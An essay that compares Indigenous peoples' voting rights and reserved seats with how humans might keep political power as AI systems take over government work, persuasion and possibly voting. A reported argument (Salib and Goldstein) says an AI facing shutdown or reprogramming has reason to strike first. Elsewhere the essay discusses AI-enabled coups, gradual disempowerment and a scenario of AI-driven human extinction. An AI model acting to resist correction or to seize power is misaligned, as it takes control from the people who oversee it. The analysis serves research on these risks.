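Courts have upheld Indigenous rights that most voters would probably have rejected. In 1974 a federal judge, George Boldt, ruled that nineteenth-century treaties entitled tribes in Washington state to up to half of the salmon that could be caught at their traditional fishing places without depleting the stock. Native Americans were about 1 per cent of the state's population and had been catching a small fraction of the fish. The Supreme Court largely upheld the ruling in 1979. Washington's voters approved a measure against special treaty fishing rights in 1984, but it had no practical effect because a state can't override a federal treaty.

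Tribes have also used money to persuade other people to vote their way. California's tribes spent more than $60 million on a 1998 ballot measure to allow casinos on their land, and it won with 62 per cent of the vote. After the state's Supreme Court struck it down, voters amended the state constitution in 2000 to allow the casinos. Native Californians were too few to pass either measure on their own. Only peoples with money to spend can do this, and many tribes far from large cities have little.

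Neither courts nor money can reliably stop a national legislature from passing a hostile law. New Zealand's courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament, which is why the tribes' victory in 2003 lasted little more than a year. When the coalition abolished the Māori Health Authority in 2024, it introduced the bill two days before the Waitangi Tribunal was due to hear an urgent challenge. The Tribunal can't inquire into a bill that is before Parliament, so the hearing could not go ahead. In the United States, the Supreme Court has accepted since 1903 that Congress can break a treaty with a tribe by passing an ordinary law. Votes and seats matter most against a legislature because they can deny a hostile law a majority, as Te Pāti Māori's overhang has done since the 2026 election, or help to replace such a law, as the Māori Party did in 2011.

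Even so, a people with very few voters can sometimes change a national law. In 1954 Congress voted to end federal recognition of the Menominee Tribe in Wisconsin, and the policy took effect in 1961. The tribe lost its reservation status, its hospital closed, and its leaders began selling lakeside land to outsiders to pay taxes. Ada Deer and other Menominee organised protests and lobbied Congress, and in 1973 the House voted by 404 to 3 to restore recognition. The tribe had only a few thousand members, too few to threaten anyone's majority. But restoring its status took almost nothing from other Americans, whereas the salmon that Judge Boldt awarded to tribes in Washington came out of other fishermen's catch.

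## Whether elections bind a government that no longer needs its people

Votes and seats can defeat a hostile law only if governments accept the results. In the cases so far, governments usually did, even when a few thousand Indigenous voters had decided the outcome. Fiji's coups are the main exception. A government that ran largely through AI systems might have less reason to accept election results.

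Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop this worry into a general hypothesis. They argue that people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden takeover. Applied to elections, their argument has three premises:

1. Governments obey election results largely because they depend on citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
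2. AI systems can replace people in all three roles.
3. Elections could then continue while the government's decisions ceased to follow them.

Kulveit and colleagues suspect that a state's need for its people gives them more control over it than voting does, though voting is more visible. A government that lives on taxes from wages loses money if its people are sick or badly taught. Its police and soldiers come from the population and can refuse an order to fire on it. Officials use judgement when they apply the law, and most people pay their taxes without anyone forcing them. Even a dictator has to keep his guards content. If AI systems did all this work, the government would carry on even if people withdrew their cooperation.

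Such a change could happen without anyone planning it. States might hand work to AI because it was cheaper or because rival states had done so. Rulers might also prefer AI officials, which would not take bribes or build up a following as long as they stayed under control. Ministers might rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws, and explain existing ones. It might then make little difference which ministers voters had chosen.

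The paper compares humanity's future with the position of Indigenous peoples only in its discussion of culture. Many Indigenous artists in North America produce more elaborate work than before and reach more people through digital media, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Kulveit and colleagues think human culture could likewise flourish but remain marginal beside a much larger AI culture. They don't discuss Indigenous votes, which are a more direct test of their argument about the state.

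### Votes that governments could have done without

Settler states in the twentieth century hardly depended on their Indigenous minorities. Colonists had mostly wanted their land. If all Native Americans had stopped working and paying taxes, the federal budget would barely have changed. Yet once Native people could register and vote, officials generally counted their ballots like anyone else's. New Zealand's National government left office in 1957 because it had lost all four Māori seats, when Māori were well under a tenth of the population. Māori had fought in both world wars, so the country did owe them something, but National is unlikely to have stepped down for fear of losing Māori soldiers or taxes.

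The premise therefore fails if it means that a government counts a group's votes because it depends on that group. Dependence on a group's work doesn't guarantee the group a vote either. South Africa's economy relied on Black workers throughout apartheid, and the government responded by controlling where they lived and worked. In Fiji, people of Indian descent grew most of the sugar cane, the main export, but the army was almost entirely indigenous Fijian. In 1987 the army overthrew the government that Indo-Fijians had helped elect, which suggests that serving as soldiers gives a group more leverage than paying taxes.

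A government's general dependence on people does not keep a country democratic. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) cites data in which 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023. All of their governments still relied on human workers, officials and soldiers.

### Who upheld the rules

A defender of the argument can reply that the majority protected Indigenous votes because it relied on the same rules itself. In South Dakota's 2002 Senate race, for example, if officials had thrown out the Pine Ridge ballots that gave Tim Johnson his narrow win, they would also have deprived more than 160,000 other voters of the senator they chose.

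The record supports this reply, because majorities were much less careful with rules that affected only the minority. Arizona kept people on reservations from voting until 1948 without affecting anyone else's vote. New Zealand's Parliament entrenched the rules for general electorates but not those for the Māori seats. Indigenous people's votes seem to have been safest when nobody could discard them without discarding other people's too.

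The premise survives in a weaker form, then. A government obeys an election if enough of the people whose cooperation it needs want it to. Suppose a government that has lost can leave office and compete again later, which is worth F to it. If it tries to stay, it succeeds with probability p and keeps an office worth V, or fails and pays a cost K. It leaves if

F > pV − (1 − p)K.

Officials and soldiers who refuse orders lower p. Workers who strike and citizens who withhold taxes lower V, because holding office is worth less when the economy has stopped. Suppose F is 30 and K is 50. If a general strike would cut V to 40, the government leaves unless its chance of success is above 89 per cent. If AI systems would keep the economy running, so that V is 100, it tries to stay whenever that chance is above 53 per cent. AI soldiers and officials could also raise the chance itself. The numbers are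 invented, but they show why automating both work and force would be more dangerous than automating either alone.

If every human belonged to the dependent group, somebody else would have to do what the majority did in South Dakota. The politicians who had just won might do it, since they would have as much reason as ever to insist on taking office, but they would need some power of their own, such as control of a regional government or of some of the AI systems. Even then, rivalry among the powerful protects the rules they compete under better than it protects a wide electorate. Eighteenth-century Britain held contested elections to Parliament when only a few per cent of its people could vote. The engineers who kept data centres and power stations running might also have leverage, though they would be few and might want different things from everyone else.

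The Indigenous cases are also reassuring partly because little was at stake. When Native votes were counted, other Americans occasionally lost a Senate seat they would otherwise have won. Obeying human voters in an economy run by AI would mean giving them control of the whole budget, so whoever controlled the AI systems would gain far more by ignoring them. On the other hand, supporting people generously might become cheap. If output grew tenfold, people could have twice as much as they have now for a fifth of the total. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that supporting people would stay cheap, because AI systems might compete with them for land, energy and raw materials.

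### Evidence from oil states

The best evidence on what happens when a government stops needing taxpayers comes from rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports had more authoritarian governments, and not only in the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities did not. The paper found at least some support for three explanations: oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy off discontent, it pays for more police and soldiers, and growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that usually accompany democracy. AI revenue could clearly have the first two effects.

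Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways that would have made them autocratic anyway. So they compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and in many of the tests they became more democratic.

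*The big oil change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on it. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, autocracies without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often when only the larger producers were counted as oil states. Likewise, if AI companies kept most of their profits, or moved them to low-tax countries, governments would need their taxpayers for longer.

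Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that even this overstates oil's effect. Most of Latin America's oil producers became democracies after the early 1980s, while the Middle East's stayed autocratic. Smith and Waldner conclude that if oil hinders democracy, it does so almost entirely in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that elsewhere it may have helped new democracies last.

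A bigger difficulty in applying any of this to elections under AI is that Ross's later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), states the finding as one about authoritarian governments, which last longer when they have petroleum. That is not evidence that an established democracy would stop obeying its voters. Norway's fuel exports were worth 13 per cent of its economy in 1995, and it remained a democracy. Alaska is closer to the Indigenous cases. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, funded itself mostly from oil for decades and has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982, yet its elections still decide who governs. It is an imperfect test because federal courts would stop a governor who cancelled an election. Oil states also still need human soldiers and officials, so they show only what happens when a government needs taxpayers less.

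That need could decline a long way. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national income. If α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε measures how far people reduce their taxable work when taxes rise, the limit is

(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)).

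With ε at 0.5, the limit is 46 per cent of national income when capital receives 40 per cent, roughly its share in the United States today. It falls below 10 per cent when capital receives 90 per cent.

Irwin and colleagues propose to make up some of the loss with a "token tax", a surcharge on AI use that only the final customer would pay. This could rescue the budget but might not make the government need its people again. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that relies on AI revenue and distributes it gains leverage over the recipients. The token tax would still give the government a reason to care how much people could afford to buy, though a weaker one if they were spending money it had given them.

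### What AI did in government in 2025 and 2026

AI replacing people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers is still mostly a forecast. Income taxes and social security contributions supply about half of tax revenue in a typical rich country, and no army has replaced most of its soldiers with AI. AI has gone furthest in office work, where it matters whether a system carries out elected officials' decisions, gives them advice they always follow, or decides without them.

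In most known uses, people decide and AI does some of the work. In May 2025 the British government announced that an AI tool had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and that officials had checked the results. The boldest plan for drafting laws came from the United Arab Emirates, whose cabinet approved an office in April 2025 to write and review them with AI. The Emirates are a rentier state whose rulers do not face elections, so voters there had no control to lose.

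Automating government work can remove a safeguard even when the software does what ministers want. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt used simple software to estimate people's incomes and demand repayment of welfare benefits. Officials had previously checked such cases by hand. The scheme sent unlawful demands to hundreds of thousands of people, and ministers defended it for years. Elected politicians remained in control, but they had removed many of the employees who might have noticed the mistake. The courts still worked as a check, and the government eventually dropped the scheme under pressure from lawsuits.

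AI advice to politicians is harder to judge. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University, objected, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." Nobody has shown that Kristersson just did what the chatbots suggested, but if politicians did, elections could have less effect on which laws pass. Suppose that one party, using its own judgement, would pass 70 of 100 proposed bills and its rival would pass 30. The election makes a difference of 40 bills. Now suppose that votes are still counted correctly, but both parties follow the same AI system's advice on 80 of the bills, and it recommends passing half of those, whichever party is in office. If the parties judge the other 20 bills as before, one passes 54 bills in total and the other 46, a difference of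 eight.

A politician could also follow AI advice every time without giving up any control, if the system worked out how best to deliver what she had promised her voters. Counting how often ministers accept advice would not distinguish these situations. A more useful test would be to give the same system the programmes of two rival parties and see whether its recommendations differed as much as the programmes did.

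There is no clear case yet of AI governing without elected people. Albania came closest in name. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and said it would keep corruption out of state contracts. But the decree that appointed his government made Rama responsible for Diella. That December, prosecutors had the head of the agency that developed it placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Appointing an AI official may therefore not prevent corruption, since the people in charge of it can still take bribes.

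In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal theorist Veitch (2025) expects AI to escape political control more completely. He argues that the law works by threatening people with penalties, which do not deter an autonomous AI system, so neither democracies nor dictatorships will be able to hold such systems to account. But a court can still punish the company or minister that deployed a system, and Veitch gives little evidence that this will stop being effective.

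### Building systems that obey elections

Even if AI replaced most officials and soldiers, people might be able to build the systems to obey election results. Such systems would sometimes have to disobey the government. After Joe Biden's narrow win in Arizona in 2020, President Trump and his lawyer pressed Rusty Bowers, the Republican speaker of the state's House of Representatives, to help replace the state's presidential electors, and Bowers refused. Votes from the Navajo and Hopi reservations, like all others in Arizona, counted partly because he and other officials refused to do what a president of their own party asked.

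Human officials are not always so firm, and an AI system might be more reliable because it would have no career to protect and no family for anyone to threaten. At least one developer, Anthropic, has tried to give its models this role. In its January 2026 document on how Claude models should behave, the company observed that people who seized power in the past needed many others to help them. It wants Claude to refuse such help, even to Anthropic. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, recommends similar rules for AI used by governments and armies, and checks for hidden loyalties.

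Copies of an AI system tend to fail together. If a coup needs the help of 20 officers, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all 20 agree is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 per cent. If 20 copies of the same AI system held those posts and always acted alike, all 20 would help if one did. The system would need a more than 98.8 per cent chance of refusing to provide as much protection as 20 officers who each have only a 20 per cent chance of refusing. Real officers watch one another and often change sides together, so the advantage of using people is smaller than this calculation suggests. But a ruler who wanted to corrupt all the copies would have to alter the system only once.

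Someone must also tell the system what counts as an election result. If it accepted whatever the electoral authorities certified, a losing government would pressure those authorities. If it judged disputed elections itself, people would have handed it the decision that elections are supposed to settle. A ruler could also lawfully change the electorate beforehand. In 1930, an AI system that followed the law perfectly would have turned reservation residents away from Arizona's polling stations, an exclusion that ended because people were willing to challenge the law.

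AI could plausibly protect elections, but that depends on who can retrain the systems and who can change the rules they follow. Several rival bodies could each hold part of that power, much as a constitutional amendment needs several bodies to agree. People would have to arrange this while governments still needed their cooperation, because afterwards a government would have little reason to accept it.

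### Whether democracy depends on passing conditions

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, thinks on wider grounds that democracy is more likely than not to recede over the coming centuries. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the past two centuries. Many social trends have lasted a couple of hundred years and then reversed. He also draws on the theory that industrialization made it less risky for elites to grant the vote and more dangerous to refuse it. Factories needed educated workers, wealth became harder for voters to seize than when it was mostly land, and crowded cities and mass armies made unrest more threatening. If machines did all the work and also suppressed protests, elites would gain little from sharing power. They might also fear voters more, since most people would live on welfare and could demand much greater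 redistribution.

Kulveit and colleagues instead expect that elections might survive but have little effect. His prediction also rests on the record of those five thousand years, which may be a poor guide. For most of that time nearly everyone farmed and few could read, so a rich and literate society might behave differently even if it did not need workers. Some changes that began only a few centuries ago, such as the spread of modern science, show no sign of reversing.

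The governments that gave Indigenous people the vote in the twentieth century needed neither their labour nor their goodwill, which counts against a purely economic account. A belief in equal citizenship seems to have played some part. But that belief developed in countries where governments already depended on most voters, and governments gave up little by acting on it. Von Knebel also doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason for modern democracy, and puts more weight on the need for armies and an educated workforce. This is not very reassuring, because AI could reduce the need for both.

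### Steering the vote

A government that could persuade its voters would not need to ignore them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people to test whether AI persuades people better than skilled humans do. In the experiments on political opinion, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged written messages with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation.

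The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them narrowed but did not eliminate its lead. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who talked to an AI system gave 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

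AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. An unrestricted system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as a person's, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion depended more on the number of claims than on the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

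Most of the effect wore off within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human conversations had fallen from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The researchers did not measure votes, and opinions on a policy are probably easier to change than loyalty to a party. The participants were also paid volunteers, and their policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, longer than most voters would give a campaign.

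Even a small lasting effect could decide a very close contest. In 2024 about 320,000 Alaskans voted on whether to repeal their election system, and repeal failed by 737 votes. Suppose a campaign had held such conversations with a tenth of those voters months earlier, and a lasting shift of 1.9 points meant that 1.9 per cent of the people it spoke to changed their vote. About 600 votes would have moved, changing the margin by about 1,200. It is generous to assume that the shift would carry over fully into votes, and the other side could have run the same kind of campaign. But a campaign in the last week might have had a much larger effect, because it would have had less time to fade.

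If both sides can use the same AI systems, the companies that supply the systems gain influence, because they can decide which positions the systems will argue for. A government that controlled those companies would have that influence too, and could win honestly counted elections for a long time. Cheap persuasion might also help small groups. A flyer was enough for the tribal council in Klukwan, but a people spread over a state can rarely afford enough canvassers to talk to everyone. An AI system could hold those conversations for them, though their opponents could probably afford more.

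### What voters can still do about AI

For now, elected politicians can restrict AI, partly because it needs land, electricity and permits. Deb Haaland, elected governor of New Mexico in November 2026, promised to issue an order on her first day pausing construction of large new data centres until the state legislature passes safeguards, according to CBS News' *2 Native American women make history in 2026 midterm elections* (2026). Her victory shows that a candidate could propose such a pause and win, though voters may not have chosen her for it, since she campaigned mainly on the cost of living and child care.

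Such a pause would bind only one state, and companies could build in another. National politicians might also overrule the states. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. New Mexico's voters therefore face a problem familiar to tribes, because a larger government can take away what they win locally. Unlike the tribes, they can still hope that enough voters elsewhere want the same thing.

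## Whether AI systems would vote, and whether they would outnumber people

AI systems can influence an election without voting in it, but some might eventually get the vote. None has it today, and some American lawmakers want to rule it out. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) counts a dozen US states that have considered bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood. Opinion could change if people came to believe that some AI systems had experiences. In the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median estimates from 50 respondents were that half of citizens would want basic protection from harm for such systems and 30 per cent would favour wider civil rights. A minority of that size could not win a referendum, but a governing party might still give AI systems the vote if it expected their support.

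### Copies as voters

One person, one vote works partly because nobody can produce voters quickly. A newborn cannot vote for 18 years, and her parents can't be sure which party she will support. An AI system can be copied onto a spare computer and run immediately, and the copy starts with the same opinions as the original. If every copy could vote, anyone with enough computers could win an election. If making, running and registering a copy cost $100 (an invented figure), the $150 million that went into Alaska's 2026 Senate race would have paid for 1.5 million voters, about five times the number of ballots cast.

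Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that if digital minds were an enormous majority, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control of welfare payments and property law. They doubt that people would accept this result even from other people. They expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, which they call tentative, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds.

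The number of voters might not even be clear. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar imagine AI systems that can split into identical copies and merge again. Such a system could become a thousand voters on the morning of an election and be one voter again by the evening.

### How soon people could lose their majority

Suppose a country has 200 million human voters and enrols one million AI systems, and the number of AI systems then doubles every year.

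| Years since enrolment began | AI voters | AI share of the electorate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 0.5% |
| 3 | 8 million | 3.8% |
| 5 | 32 million | 13.8% |
| 7 | 128 million | 39.0% |
| 8 | 256 million | 56.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 million | 83.7% |

After five years, the AI systems' share of the electorate is about the same as the Māori share of New Zealand's votes in 2026. They gain a majority in the eighth year, but they could decide elections much sooner. If people split 52 to 48, the margin would be 8 million votes, and in the fourth year the AI systems would have enough votes to overturn it if they all backed the losing side.

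A shortage of chips or electricity could slow this growth. If the number of AI systems doubled every two years, people would keep their majority until the sixteenth year. Giving each AI system only part of a vote would delay the end of that majority by less. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether AI systems with a 15 per cent chance of being persons should each have 15 per cent of a vote. He thinks this could still "wreak havoc" if there were enough of them. In the example above, it would postpone the end of the human majority only from the eighth year to the eleventh.

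Settlers overtook Māori more slowly. In 1840, roughly 2,000 Europeans lived in New Zealand among perhaps 80,000 Māori. The European population doubled every three or four years and became the majority in about 1858. AI voters who started at the same ratio of one to forty and doubled every year would outnumber people in a little over five years. But the settlers had political control before they had a majority. When their Parliament first met in 1854, Māori still outnumbered them, though few Māori could vote.

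Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe several scenarios in which AI causes the deaths of nearly everyone. In one, nobody intends the deaths, which follow humans' loss of their voting majority. People befriend their robots, argue about whether owning them is slavery, and give them legal rights in more and more places. Politicians promise to follow the advice of AI systems, which later win office themselves. Robots then take over most production and consumption, and humans become a minority of the electorate with little power "even as a bloc". Solar panels and other machinery replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most of the remaining people starve.

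Critch and Tsimerman offer the story as something to avoid. Its dates look early, with robots joining the workforce as legal persons in 2030. For it to happen, AI voters would have to be a majority and also agree with one another, or at least not care enough about people to save some farmland. By that point in the story, people have also lost their economic power, so their small share of the vote is only part of the reason they cannot protect themselves.

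### Two differences from the Indigenous cases

People would begin with the political control that settlers had. They are the whole electorate, hold every seat in every legislature, and can decide whether AI systems vote. Māori could not decide whether settlers voted, and the Kanak could not decide whether the French citizens who moved to New Caledonia did. An outnumbered people had to ask the majority for protections that humans could write for themselves in advance.

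In another respect, humans might be in a much worse position than any Indigenous people has been. Māori faced settlers who were no more capable than they were, and whose numbers could grow only through immigration and births. Māori fought British regiments, learned English law and won cases in the settlers' courts. AI systems might outnumber humans a thousand to one and surpass them in law, persuasion and war. No Indigenous case shows how people would fare against such opponents.

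All but one of the main proposals for protecting human votes resemble measures from the Indigenous cases, so they can be judged partly on how those measures have worked.

### A vote for humans only

The simplest rule is to let only humans vote. The nearest counterpart is New Caledonia's frozen electoral roll, but the French parliament, which the Kanak have almost no part in electing, can change that roll. A human-only rule would be safer at first, because only humans and their representatives could repeal it.

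The danger would come from disagreement among people. Suppose a government expects to lose the next election by 52 to 48, or 8 million votes out of 200 million. It could win by giving the vote to slightly more than 10 million AI systems that favoured it by nine to one. Its opponents might promise to reverse the change, but they would first have to win an election in which those systems voted. North Island politicians had a similar interest in creating the Māori seats in 1867. Entrenchment would make it harder to extend the vote this way, since the government would need votes from the party it was trying to beat.

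While the rule lasted, only people would vote, so they would not need to hold the balance of power between AI blocs. AI systems could still influence how people voted.

It may also be hard to say who is human. Bostrom and Shulman think a sufficiently accurate computer emulation of a person's brain would be conscious and could count as that person's survival. If someone continued her life this way, the law would have to specify whether she kept her vote.

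### A fixed human share of seats

A constitution could instead let AI systems vote but reserve a share of seats for members whom only humans elect. This resembles the Māori seats, except that people might reserve a majority for themselves. If humans hold a share *s* of the seats and the AI members vote together against a bill, it passes only if at least about 1/(2*s*) of the human members support it.

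| Human seats out of 100 | Human members needed to pass a law without AI support |
|---|---|
| 55 | 51 of 55 (93%) |
| 60 | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| 75 | 51 of 75 (68%) |
| 90 | 51 of 90 (57%) |

Suppose people hold 60 seats in a 100-seat legislature, divided 33 to 27 between two parties, and an AI bloc holds the other 40. To pass a measure without the AI bloc, 51 of the 60 human legislators, or 85 per cent, would have to agree, which seldom happens on anything controversial. Any two of the three groups can form a majority, so under the Banzhaf index the AI bloc has as much power as either human party. A human majority of seats would protect people against a measure that nearly all of them opposed, but on other questions the AI bloc could often choose which human party won.

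People with fewer than half the seats could be pivotal only if the AI members were divided. With 30 human seats and rival AI blocs of 40 and 30, a united human party would have a third of the power. If one AI bloc had 52 seats, the human party would have no power. The human party would also have to be willing to work with either bloc, as Winston Peters was in 1996, and the blocs would have to stay rivals. Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to be especially good at enforcing agreements, though they are less sure that it would help parties reach them. Two AI blocs that could make a binding deal would need human votes less.

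The same problem would arise with an equal vote and no reserved seats. After ten years in the example above, people who split 80 to 20 would give their preferred side a lead of 120 million votes. That lead could decide the result if the billion or so AI voters split more evenly than about 56 to 44. Three years later, with 8.2 billion AI voters, the AI vote would have to be closer than about 50.7 to 49.3. Copies of a few systems might rarely split that evenly.

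If an ordinary majority could abolish the reserved seats, the 40 AI members would need the votes of only 11 of the 60 human members. The constitution could also require a majority of the human members to approve any change in a separate vote. That would give people the veto that Māori lack over the abolition of their seats, although 31 of the 60 human members could still vote to give up the protection.

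A fixed share of seats can also work against the people who receive it, as the four original Māori seats did by capping Māori influence. If 200 million people kept half the seats while AI voters grew to 2 billion, each human vote would count ten times as much as an AI vote. That advantage would be larger than the one European voters had over Māori in 1867.

### One vote for each original

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who duplicates herself might have to share her voting power with the copies. A person who made nine copies would then have a tenth of a vote, as would each copy, so nobody could gain votes by copying herself. Under the same rule, an AI system and all its copies would share one vote.

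Its closest Indigenous counterparts are rules about who may enrol, such as New Zealand's ancestry rule before 1975 and New Caledonia's freeze. Both required officials to sort people who did not fall neatly into two groups. AI systems might be even harder to sort. A developer could copy a system a million times, alter each copy slightly, and claim that each was a separate system. If two systems merged, officials would have to decide whether the result had one vote or two.

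A legislature could repeal the rule, or an electoral authority could weaken it by accepting trivial variants as originals. If people disagreed about AI policy, the party that expected AI support would want a loose definition of an original, and its rivals would want a strict one. A strict definition might allow a few thousand AI votes among 200 million, which would matter only in an extremely close election. If the definition were loose, people could soon be a minority again, and their influence would depend on divisions among AI voters.

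The rule may also be unfair to the copies. Identical twins each have a vote because they live separate lives, and two copies of an AI system might come to want different things after years of different work. Bostrom and Shulman think closely related AI systems might hold some rights collectively. They also think the law could limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the incentive to make them, even though the copies had done nothing wrong.

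### An AI delegate for each person

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that uses her opinions to vote on each bill as she would. She could instruct the agent or take over at any time. Lavi's aim is direct democracy, which is impractical today because nobody has time to study every bill. Copying AI systems would not dilute anyone's vote, since 200 million citizens would have exactly 200 million voting agents.

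This idea has no close Indigenous counterpart, because closed electorates and reserved seats determine whose votes count, while a delegate would change how each voter decides. In principle, delegates would also reproduce people's disagreements faithfully, and there would be no separate AI voters to outnumber humans. In practice, many delegates would probably run on the same model. If one company supplied 120 million of them, and an update moved 2 per cent of its delegates from supporting a bill to opposing it, the margin would change by 4.8 million votes, or 2.4 per cent of all votes cast, and few citizens might notice.

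Lavi takes manipulation seriously, and privacy too, because a delegate must know its owner's politics, but she considers power the most pressing problem. Leaders would have to build the system and then give up their own power to it, which people who win power seldom want to do. The same leaders, or whoever ran the system later, could presumably switch it off or redesign it. She defends the proposal as a long shot worth taking because she thinks the present course will end terribly.

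Direct democracy could also hurt a human minority. Te Pāti Māori's five seats blocked a government in 2026 because parties need stable majorities in Parliament. If every citizen's delegate voted on every bill, no party would need those five seats, and Māori would face a national majority each time, much as they face local majorities in the polls on Māori wards. Lavi accepts that constitutional principles would have to be harder to change than ordinary laws.

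Others would give AI a smaller role. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI should help large numbers of people reason together without changing the structure of representation. One concern behind this view is that having to justify their views to others leads people to change their minds, which might happen less if delegates argued for them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is more open to AI systems representing people in lawmaking that those people lack the capacity to follow. It also expects that governments will need laws to keep people involved in important decisions, because competition will push governments to use AI instead.

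### Who would enforce the protection

Any of these rules could fail as Fiji's constitutions did, if those with force ignored it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently, which could include the rights of a minority. Exact copies of these systems would not gradually lose their commitment to the agreement, as human institutions can. But they could enforce a tyrant's rule just as permanently, and each side would have to be able to inspect them for hidden flaws. The two sides might also understand the agreement differently, as Māori and the British did with the Treaty of Waitangi. In the English text the chiefs ceded sovereignty, while the Māori text, which most of them signed, used a word closer to "governance". A people dealing with far more capable AI systems might have even more trouble knowing what it had agreed to.

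Shulman and Bostrom also consider creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to preserve human rights and privileges. Humans would then not need to outvote these minds or hold the deciding votes among them. But the minds would consent because their makers had designed them to. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether we would accept parents engineering their children's preferences in the same way. Canada's assimilation policy is a less comfortable comparison, since its officials also wanted to change who Indigenous people were before treating them as full citizens.

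### Property and contracts without the vote

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, mainly to keep people safe. If a company can switch off or reprogram any AI system whose goals differ from its own, a capable system has reason to attack first, which gives people reason to do the same. Trade could change this by giving each side more to gain from the other's survival than from its destruction.

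Salib and Goldstein are much less enthusiastic about political rights for AI systems. They call these rights "probably superfluous" in their introduction, and make no strong prediction either way in their fuller discussion. If politics is mainly a contest over public money, anything AI systems gained by voting would be a loss to people, and they doubt that people would keep a promise to let AI systems vote. If votes mainly protect other rights, AI systems without them might lose their property to heavy taxes. But Salib and Goldstein observe that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship usually keep their property although they can't vote, because a government that seized it would lose the benefits of trade.

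They oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce without oversight, since copies could soon outnumber people by orders of magnitude. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also says there is a case for property, contract and tort rights for digital people, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power.

Indigenous history suggests that property is poorly protected without political power. Foreign companies can leave, and their own governments may retaliate for them. Māori had neither option when Parliament passed the Foreshore and Seabed Act in 2004. Settlers also wanted Māori land more than they wanted to trade for it. Salib and Goldstein's own model allows for AI systems to treat people similarly. AI systems that are short of computer chips, which people don't need to live, may gain by paying people to do other work,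 but if they are short of energy, which people do need, they may gain more by taking it. A human minority might therefore want votes or a veto as well as property.

### The objection to leaving AI systems out

Any rule that protects people by excluding AI systems may wrong those systems. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an AI system called Emma whose mind is much like an ordinary adult's. She has no say in the laws and company rules she lives under. She can't vote or own property, and the company that made her doesn't let her form political opinions, in case they annoy its customers. Her position resembles that of Native people in Arizona before 1948, whom the law treated as under guardianship.

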